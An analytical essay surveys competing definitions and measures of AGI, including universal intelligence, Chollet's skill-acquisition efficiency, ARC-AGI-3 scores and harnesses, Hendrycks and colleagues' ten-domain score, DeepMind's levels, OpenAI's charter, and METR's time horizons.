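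Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any computable agent, however stupid it seems, there is a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. They also showed that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of a perfect agent, can score close to the minimum if built for one reference machine and scored on another.

Defenders can reply that switching between any two reference machines changes complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. But a difference of three bits was enough to reverse the ranking of A and B. It seems better to require a simple reference machine, which would exclude machines contrived to favor a particular agent. However, there are many simple machines, and no generally accepted way to choose between them.

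The formula's preference for simplicity is also open to question. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decision-making in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the formula. Simple hypotheses are easier to work with, but that doesn't make them more likely to be true. And even if an agent should reason as if the world were simple, it doesn't follow that its performance in simple worlds should count for more.

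### Whether anything is general in an absolute sense

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that the problem affects every definition of AGI. On his account, a claim that a system is an AGI must specify four things: a set of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power, memory, data and time. He measures generality as

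*G*(*A*) = average of *Π*(*τ*, *A*; *B*) over tasks *τ* drawn from *D*,

where *Π* is the performance of the system *A* on the task *τ* within the budget *B*, and *D* is the distribution of tasks. Without these choices, Majumdar holds, the claim that a system is an AGI is not false but undefined.

He argues that a universal problem-solver is either impossible or not really universal. If the tasks include every problem that one can state precisely, they include some that no program can solve, such as deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop. If someone restricts the tasks to avoid this, "general" just means good at the chosen tasks. Learning doesn't avoid the difficulty either, because the no-free-lunch results show that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible patterns in data.

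Universal intelligence specifies its tasks and weights, so Majumdar's argument doesn't make it undefined. The argument does show that choosing a reference machine is one case of a wider problem, since any measure of generality has to weight tasks somehow. As with the frame-dependence of agency, this doesn't make the answer a matter of opinion. A system that does at least as well as another on every task will have at least as high an average, whatever the weights. In other cases, people can usually say which tasks they care about.

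Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can stop a system from being an AGI, because it may fail badly on tasks that the original distribution hardly included. How worrying this is depends on what "small" means. If the change moves only 1% of the probability to new tasks, and performance runs from 0 to 1, the average can't fall by more than 0.01. The system would stop counting as an AGI only if its average was already within 0.01 of the threshold. But if the change slightly rewords every task, a system could in principle go from passing nearly all of them to failing nearly all of them. This is a more realistic danger, and researchers can test for it.

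Majumdar argues that no computer program can correctly decide for every system whether it is an AGI, and that a system can't certify itself as one. People can still collect good evidence about a particular system, just as programmers can test ordinary software.

Goals also come from outside the system in Majumdar's framework. To deal with autonomy, he introduces a distribution of goals and a rule that converts each goal into a task. The system has to carry out whatever goals the distribution provides, so it can be fully autonomous in his sense without originating any of them.

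### Efficiency in acquiring skills

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) begins from the complaint that skill is poor evidence of intelligence. A developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a task by programming in enough knowledge or training it on enough examples. Much of the intelligence in a chess engine therefore belongs to its programmers. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns what it already knows, and what it experiences, into skill at new tasks. With the details left out, his formula is

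intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)].

The difficulty of generalising to a task is how much the task differs from what the system has already met. If two systems with equal prior knowledge become equally good at a new card game, one after 50 games and the other after 50,000, the quicker learner is more intelligent. If each system's prior knowledge is equivalent to another 50 games, the totals are 100 and 50,050, and the quicker learner is about 500 times as efficient.

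Chollet's definition differs from universal intelligence, which depends only on what an agent does. A huge table of correct responses would get a perfect score under Legg and Hutter's formula in every environment it covered. Chollet would count the table as prior knowledge, so it would score very low on his measure.

Prior knowledge and experience are hard to measure, however. A language model has read far more text than any person, but people inherit brains that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and it isn't clear how to compare the two. Chollet's practical solution was to design tasks that need only what he calls core knowledge, such as the ideas of an object or a number, which people acquire very early in life. The measure's usefulness also depends on its purpose. A company that needs its billing system moved cares whether the AI agent can do the job, and probably not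 how many examples it needed in training.

Chollet's definition requires even less agency than Legg and Hutter's. A system could in principle acquire skills efficiently from examples that someone gave it, without taking any initiative. The first two ARC-AGI benchmarks tested roughly this, with static puzzles in which the system had to work out a pattern from a few examples.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the benchmark, from March 2026, requires systems to act in a set of turn-based games with no instructions. A system has to explore, work out the rules and what counts as winning, and then plan and carry out a way to win. People with no preparation solved all 135 environments, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can,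 as efficiently as a human can.

The score depends on the number of moves as well as on winning. For each level it is

(human moves / system's moves)²,

up to a maximum of 1. The human number comes from the second-best of ten people who were playing for the first time. A system that takes 20 moves where this person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 moves gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Because of the squaring, a low score can mean that a system won very inefficiently, so 1% is not the same as solving one game in a hundred.

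At the launch, The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.37%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, gives the next records as 0.43%, 1.5% and then 7.8%. The table lists the records, with results under the developer's preferred settings in a separate column.

| Model | ARC Prize's standard test | With the provider's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March) | 0.37% | – |
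| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a later OpenAI model had scored 100% and that ARC Prize had confirmed the result, but the article didn't specify the harness. Users complained that the model paused during long tasks to ask odd questions and sometimes repeated steps in a loop. It scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra on one index of programming ability.

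The games in ARC-AGI-3 are new to the system, but their style may be familiar. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with familiar mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. These results don't show what Anthropic trained it on. But experience is in the denominator of Chollet's formula, and ARC-AGI-3 counts only the moves a system makes during the test, not any earlier practice. A high score is therefore better evidence that a system can master such games than that it learns as efficiently as a person.

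### What the two harnesses measure

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from different harnesses. ARC Prize says its Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The model loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves that reasoning, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses long histories so the model can reuse earlier work.

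Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness with Astra's higher score, and memory certainly made a large difference. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting and 38.6% at the medium one, but with the Provider Adapter it scored over 98% at both. The whole test also cost less with the Provider Adapter, about $19,000 instead of $26,000, because Astra didn't have to keep working out the same things.

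The dispute had begun in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and condensed histories. In a reply reported by The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejected harnesses designed for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to every customer, as long as developers report them and their cost. He also acknowledged that different settings for different companies could make comparisons unfair.

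An earlier experiment explains why he objects to custom harnesses. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The harness's writers had evidently supplied the knowledge of how to play. General-purpose memory, by contrast, contains no hints about any particular game, and human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

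The harness can't explain all of the difference in scores, because the newer model, Astra, did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both versions of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with OpenAI's settings and Astra scored 99.9% with roughly similar ones, while on the standard test they scored 7.8% and 62.7%. The Standard score is more useful for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter score is a better guide to what a customer can get from the whole system. The whole system is also what acts, since a model can't make a move without a harness.

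### Inferring a goal and having one

ARC Prize lists "goal-setting" among the four abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, alongside exploration, modelling, and planning and execution. It explains goal-setting as identifying which future states to aim for when rewards are rare. The designer of each game has already decided what counts as winning, so "goal inference" would be a more accurate name than "goal-setting", which suggests that the system chooses its own goals.

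A system can infer a goal without having it, just as a detective can work out that a suspect wants an inheritance without wanting it herself. To have a goal, a system must also tend to bring it about. In the games, Astra acts on what it has inferred and usually wins in few moves, so it plausibly has the goal of reaching the winning position while it plays.

This still looks like a subgoal, because the game's designer chose the winning position and the testers chose to have the model play. In principle, researchers could check by letting a system discover how to win and then telling it to lose instead. If it immediately started losing on purpose, it had been pursuing the win only as a way of doing what someone asked. If it kept trying to win, this would be some evidence of a final goal, although the behavior might also be a habit from training, like the key collecting that Arghal and colleagues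 observed in their grid experiment.

As with the measures of goal-directedness, a perfect score doesn't show whether a system has goals of its own. A player with strong wishes of her own might ignore the puzzle, arrange the coloured blocks into a picture and score badly.

Goal inference increases a system's autonomy because people no longer have to spell out what they want. An AI agent that can work out what a billing system is for needs fewer instructions than one that can't.

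## AGI as a match for the human mind

Many definitions of AGI are based on whether a machine can do what people can do with their minds, rather than on how well it would learn or reach goals in every possible environment. Researchers who share this human standard disagree about whether AGI exists. In October 2025, a group of 33 researchers scored GPT-5 at 57% on a scale where 100% means AGI. Four months later, four academics argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence.

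### A score in ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, on which most modern intelligence tests are based. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It has three layers, with the g factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard list has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and based their ten domains on the rest.

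Each domain is worth 10 percentage points. The table gives one example task for each.

| Domain | Example task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Calculate a probability involving several dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a 14-day trip that fits the available flights | 0 | 7 |
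| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier that day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
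| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 did best on the kinds of knowledge and skill that people write about most, and had no appreciable ability to store new long-term memories. Developers often work around this by giving a model a very long text to read each time, such as a company's entire codebase. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that these make a system look more general than it is. They think long inputs are too expensive and unreliable to replace memory in work that takes days or weeks.

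The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and people grade the systems by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but it also lets two graders reach different totals. The published scores are old by the standards of the field and reveal little about the models of 2026, though *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used them in November of that year.

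Most people would not score 100% either. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a full score represents someone "highly proficient" in every domain, not just someone with a degree. If the human employee were deaf, she would lose most of the auditory processing points, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence.

### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

A system with a perfect score in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage would get

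(9 × 100% + 0%) / 10 = 90%.

Hendrycks and colleagues give this example themselves. They warn that such a system would have a form of amnesia despite its high score, and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, similarly objects to equal weights, because a system could earn nine points for speed and still be unable to retain anything between sessions.

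Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a less forgiving way to combine the scores. If *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the domain scores, written as numbers from 0 to 1, their generalised mean is

*M*(*p*) = [(*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10]^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, *M*(*p*) is the ordinary average of the ten scores. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. At *p* = 0 it is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean. Fourati's final score is the average of *M*(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. He replaces any zero with one millionth, since a single zero would otherwise make the geometric mean zero.

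For the system with nine perfect domains, the geometric mean is the tenth root of 0.000001, or about 25%, and Fourati's final score is about 38%. His method scores GPT-4 at 7% and GPT-5 at 24%. He points out that GPT-5's score is close to the 10% to 18% that versions of GPT-5 achieved on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. This is weak support for his method, because percentages on two unrelated scales can easily be similar by chance.

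The method is also very sensitive to scores near zero. If Fourati had replaced zeros with one billionth instead of one millionth, the geometric mean in the example would be about 13% instead of 25%. If the system's memory score rose from zero to 1%, the geometric mean would rise to 63%, while the ordinary average would go from 90% to 90.1%. A severe weakness therefore has little effect on the ordinary average, while the geometric mean depends heavily on how one scores an ability the system barely has.

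Human cases don't clearly favour either method. Fourati argues that mental abilities depend on one another, so a serious weakness in one usually limits the whole mind. But in 1953 a patient known as H.M. had an operation for epilepsy that left him almost unable to form new memories of facts or events. His IQ afterwards was above average, and he could hold a conversation and solve problems, though he could not have lived alone or kept the human employee's job. His case supports the 90% if the aim is to measure intelligence, and the 38% if the aim is to measure the ability to manage in the world.

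### Levels of AGI

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, compares nine earlier definitions and related ideas. It concludes that a good definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it or whether it is conscious. The definition should cover mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. It also should not require that the system be in use, since a law or a union agreement might prevent a capable system from being deployed.

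Their classification combines performance with generality. The table gives their examples, which are from 2023. They later renamed the "Virtuoso" level "Exceptional".

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – | Calculator software | Online marketplaces where people do small tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
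| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (superintelligence) |

Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its written English against that of fluent people. To be a Competent AGI, a system must reach the 50th percentile on *most* mental tasks. They don't specify which tasks or what proportion, but they expect the proportion to be very high and below 100%, because individual people also have gaps. In practice, they would accept a system as general once testers had to look for very unusual tasks to make it fail.

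The table supports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that generality comes in degrees. Stockfish, which only plays chess, is in the same cell as AlphaZero, which also learned Go and the Japanese game shogi. A program that could do half of all office work but no mathematics would have no obvious place in the table. Even if any definition of AGI needs a threshold, it would still be useful to know how far below it a system is.

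### Autonomy on a separate scale

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately, by how people and the system divide the work.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil |
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and automates minor parts | Checking grammar |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising documents |
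| 3. Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals | Training against a chess program |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads and the person gives guidance | Using AI for scientific discovery |
| 5. Agent | The AI works fully autonomously | A personal assistant that runs by itself |

They separate the scales because people choose how much autonomy to give a system. Someone could build an AGI and never let it act alone, just as a learner may have to take a driving test in an ordinary car even if self-driving cars are available. Similarly, the chatbot and the AI agent can contain the same language model, but the chatbot is a Consultant, while the agent moving the billing system is close to the top of the autonomy scale during the week that nobody steps in.

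The scales are connected because greater ability makes more autonomy practical. Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to work well only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence, since their idea of a fully autonomous system includes knowing when to consult a person. But a company can easily connect a mediocre model to a harness and leave it unattended, though this may be unwise.

### DeepMind's 2026 framework

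In March 2026, a group at Google DeepMind that included Morris and Shane Legg published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which replaces a single level with a profile of ten mental faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

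Testers would give people and AI systems the same tasks under the same conditions, then report what percentage of people each system outperforms in each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should check the results. The framework came with only hypothetical profiles and no scores for real systems. Good tests are lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so Google launched a public competition to create some.

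The comparison group has also changed, from adults skilled at each task to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. This can make a large difference. A system that writes poor but working code would do better than the median adult, who can't program, but worse than the median programmer.

However, the new standard is more demanding than it looks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* describes a system above the median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the human sample, but far fewer than half of people are above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be. The real share must be higher, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Even so, such a system would have a better all-round profile than most people.

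Hendrycks and colleagues include speed, but the framework leaves it out of the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and networks. The framework also tests the whole system, including its tools, because the model alone is hard to isolate and is not what people use. This makes a system's apparent intelligence depend on its harness. The framework's analogy is deciding that a person becomes cleverer when she picks up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A history quiz no longer tests a system's memory if the system can look up dates online. As a partial solution, the framework gives the human participants the same tools.

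### The claim that AGI has already arrived

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, co-author of the AI textbook that defines agents by sensing and acting, argued that the chatbots of the time were already AGI. They thought the chatbots were general in the topics they could discuss, the tasks they could do, the languages they knew and the kinds of input they could handle, such as text and images. They compared them to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

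Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave particular weight to a fifth kind of generality, the ability to learn a task from instructions. For example, a user can invent the word "equiantonyms" for opposites with the same number of letters and ask a chatbot for examples. The chatbot will attempt the task, though no engineer planned for it. Older systems could do only the tasks their developers had trained them for, even if there were several. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig saw this ability to learn from instructions as what separates general from narrow AI, and regarded the chatbots' many mistakes as a separate matter.

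Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, replied that claims of this kind have a long history and still aren't true. He later co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, which gave GPT-4 a score of only 27%. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is essential but held that it must come with adequate performance, so a model that attempts any calculation and often gets it wrong is not yet general enough. They classified the same chatbots as Emerging AGI. The dispute is mostly about what the term "AGI" means, since both sides agreed that the chatbots had broad abilities but were unreliable.

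In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made a stronger claim about better models, concluding that "by reasonable standards" there are now artificial systems "that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). The four authors, who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics at the University of California San Diego, began with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a written conversation. Other researchers at their university had reported in March 2025 that GPT-4.5 passed as human in 73% of conversations when told to play a particular kind of person.

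Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence and ask that AI systems be compared with them fairly. People vary widely in ability and nobody is good at everything, so it would be unfair to require an AI system to have no gaps. They also criticise sceptics who respond to each success by predicting failure at something slightly harder, and call this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

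The criticism is fair when aimed at someone who never says what would change her mind. But it can be reasonable to drop a test after a machine passes it. Morris and colleagues concluded that imitation games often show how easily people are fooled, which is a good reason to stop relying on them. The argument about human variation is harder to answer. It suggests that a zero in one domain, like GPT-5's for memory storage, doesn't have to rule out general intelligence in a system, just as it didn't in H.M. Hendrycks and colleagues require a full score, so much of the disagreement is about how many gaps a general intelligence can have.

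### Whether good performance is enough

Some critics reject the comparison itself. When a person passes a law exam, we assume she can do many related things that weren't on the exam, because people who can do one can usually do the others. A language model may have learned to answer such questions without acquiring the related abilities. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell raised this problem in a 2023 article in *Science*, *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, and warned that a model may have seen the test questions in training or may rely on accidental patterns in them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept that passing professional exams didn't make the models of 2023 lawyers or doctors, and they call for better tests.

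This is a good reply to Mitchell's objection, which concerns the quality of the evidence, but it doesn't answer the philosopher Edward Feser, who denies that any performance could show that a machine thinks. He argues this in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (2013), using an example from Saul Kripke. A function called "quus" gives the same answers as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise always gives 5. If a calculator has only ever handled numbers below 57, its answers fit both functions equally well. Feser argues that looking inside it wouldn't settle the matter, because the same physical parts could count as an adding machine or as a "quadding" machine that will malfunction with larger numbers. For any machine, some such function will fit everything it ever does. He concludes that only its makers' intentions settle which function it computes, whereas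 a person who adds really is adding. Feser therefore holds that thought can't be a purely physical process, and that no computer thinks.

Feser's argument applies equally well to brains. He accepts this and concludes that the human intellect is partly immaterial. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must believe that something physical makes it true that a person is adding, and would then need to explain why a machine could not have it too. Feser's objection, like Searle's Chinese room, also does not affect definitions based on performance. An AI system that could do everything a well-educated adult can do with her mind would be an AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition even if Feser were right.

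### Why these definitions leave out independent agency

All these definitions are based on abilities, and none requires a system to have a final goal that no one else set. Hendrycks and colleagues test planning, but it is worth only one point out of 100, and the examiner supplies the goal. They treat independence separately, as a feature of "Self-Sustaining AI" that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and that might arrive before or after AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether a system can pass by doing the tasks only when someone prompts it. If it can, a chatbot that never acts on its own initiative could be an AGI.

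The 2026 framework comes closer to agency because it includes executive functions, the abilities that make goal-directed behaviour possible. But it distinguishes what a system can do from its propensities, or what it tends to do, such as taking risks willingly. The framework treats propensities as important for safety but leaves them for separate study. Under this division, general intelligence includes the ability to pursue a goal but not a tendency to pursue goals of one's own.

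Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are less definite about agency. They describe the view that an AI system is just a tool, like a screwdriver, and that any agency belongs to the person who made it or uses it. They find this convincing for a program that only reads printed text, but less so for a language model, which has skills its makers never imagined and can write its own prompts. Their example is a system that researches products, negotiates with a manufacturer and runs the sales after someone tells it to make a million dollars. Such a system is very unlike a screwdriver, but it is still choosing subgoals for a goal that someone else set. They are clearer about consciousness, which they leave out of the definition because nobody can measure it and it would make no difference to a system's test results.

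Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't form their own goals as people do, but they don't think intelligence requires this. On their view, an oracle that spoke only when consulted could still be highly intelligent. Mitchell, however, argued in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that human intelligence is closely bound up with emotions, desires and a sense of self and autonomy, and that it isn't clear whether intelligence can be separated from them. Language models are some evidence that it can, since GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics without any obvious desires. But Mitchell was writing about human intelligence as a whole, and someone who shares her doubts could point to everything GPT-5 could not do.

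Morris and colleagues' reason, that autonomy depends on how a system is deployed, works well for autonomy but not for independent agency. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) objects that their autonomy levels describe how people choose to use a system, not its own capacity to direct itself. A company can decide at any time whether its AI agent must ask permission before changing the billing system, but it can't decide in the same way whether training has left the model with a final goal that nobody intended. A system with such a goal could be at any autonomy level from Tool to Agent.

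## AGI as human work done without supervision

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Definitions like this compare machines with people at their jobs, so a machine can qualify whether or not its mental abilities resemble a person's. OpenAI's definition also requires autonomy, unlike the definitions based on the human mind.

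### OpenAI's definition

"Highly autonomous" seems to exclude the chatbot, however good its answers are, because someone has to ask for each one. OpenAI didn't specify how much autonomy counts as high, so it's unclear whether a system that works all week but asks its manager two questions a day would qualify. Many human professionals ask more than that. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* doesn't include the autonomy requirement. It describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which a very good chatbot could be.

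The definition uses the plural "systems" and does not require any one of them to be general. Ten thousand programs, each better than people at a single occupation, could arguably meet it together, although the founders of AGI research would have called each one narrow.

"Outperform humans" does not specify which humans. A system may be better than the median bookkeeper and worse than the best one. It is also unclear whether cost counts. Many companies would replace a worker with a machine that did the job equally well for a tenth of the price, even though the quality of the work would be no better.

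"Most" can mean most jobs or most wages. Suppose that 60 of 100 workers earn £20,000 a year and the other 40 earn £60,000. A system that outperforms only the better-paid group can do 40% of the jobs, but those jobs account for £2.4 million of the £3.6 million in wages, or 67%. "Economically valuable" presumably excludes unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, but it does include physical work.

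These ambiguities affect a promise in the same charter. If a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. People can estimate that chance only if they know what counts as success. The company has since put less emphasis on the term AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 as more concerned with the present than the charter was.

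### Survey definitions and METR's definition

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about "high-level machine intelligence" instead. An early definition, which Sarma and colleagues trace to Müller and Bostrom, described machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Katja Grace and colleagues set a higher standard in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asking when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Unaided" has much the same role here as "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's definition.

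In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the median estimate for a 50% chance of machines that could do every *task* was 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier. For machines that could do every *occupation*, it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date partly by saying that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both cases, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year difference therefore seems to come largely from the wording of the questions, which is a good reason not to rely much on either date.

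METR uses "AGI" to mean AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complex projects that take months. A long project is harder than a series of short tasks that take the same total time, because mistakes can build up and later decisions depend on earlier ones.

| Definition | Amount of work | Human standard | Physical work | Autonomy | Final goals no one else set |
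|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Unspecified | Not excluded | Required | Not required |
| Early surveys | Most professions | Typical person | Not excluded | Implied | Not required |
| Grace and colleagues' survey | Every task | Human workers, on quality and cost | Included | Required | Not required |
| METR | Vast majority of non-physical work | Expert | Excluded | Implied | Not required |

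### Working for someone else

The human employee and the AI agent both do economically valuable work all week on a project her manager chose. An AI agent that did this job and most others better than people, with nobody stepping in, would meet OpenAI's definition of AGI even if customers chose all its projects.

OpenAI seems to have this kind of system in mind. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* commits the company to AI that helps people pursue their own goals, and holds that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control". Aiming for AGI as well would be odd if "highly autonomous" meant having independent goals, but makes sense if it only means working without supervision.

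Sarma and colleagues list another definition, "autonomous goal-pursuit", which requires systems to formulate and pursue complex goals independently, "without human specification of methods". This sounds more demanding, but if people leave only the methods open, the system is just choosing subgoals, as the AI agent does when it decides to test the new database before switching over.

A system with no final goals of its own could do even jobs that seem to require them, though it couldn't do them for its own sake. A company founder decides what to sell, but an investor could instruct a system to start a profitable company, and all its later decisions would then be subgoals. A good accountant is a better example of a job that seems to require one's own goals, because she refuses to falsify the books even when her employer tells her to, and her employer didn't make her honest. But developers can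 train a system to refuse such orders, and honesty is then a goal that the developers set.

### How METR calculates time horizons

METR's main measure of progress towards long projects is the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

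METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, if one expert takes two hours and another takes eight, the length of the task is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The curve has the form

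P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Suppose *h* is 320 minutes and, to keep the arithmetic simple, *β* is 1. The agent then has a 33% chance at a task of 640 minutes and an 80% chance at one of 80 minutes. To have a 99% chance, it would need a task of about three minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because accurate ones would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

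| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (spring 2026) | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR (2026), a January update. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had made the values for recent models up to 20% too high. The last two are later METR estimates.

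In the January update, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A month of full-time work is roughly 160 hours, ten times Mythos Preview's horizon of 16 hours. If growth continued, the horizon would reach a month of work in about ten months at the faster rate and 21 months at the slower one. Even then, models would complete projects of that length only half the time.

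### What time horizons leave out

An AI agent's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, and an agent can run for a week without achieving anything.

METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks in this suite. Of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated how long the rest would take them. The results also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed the suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes.

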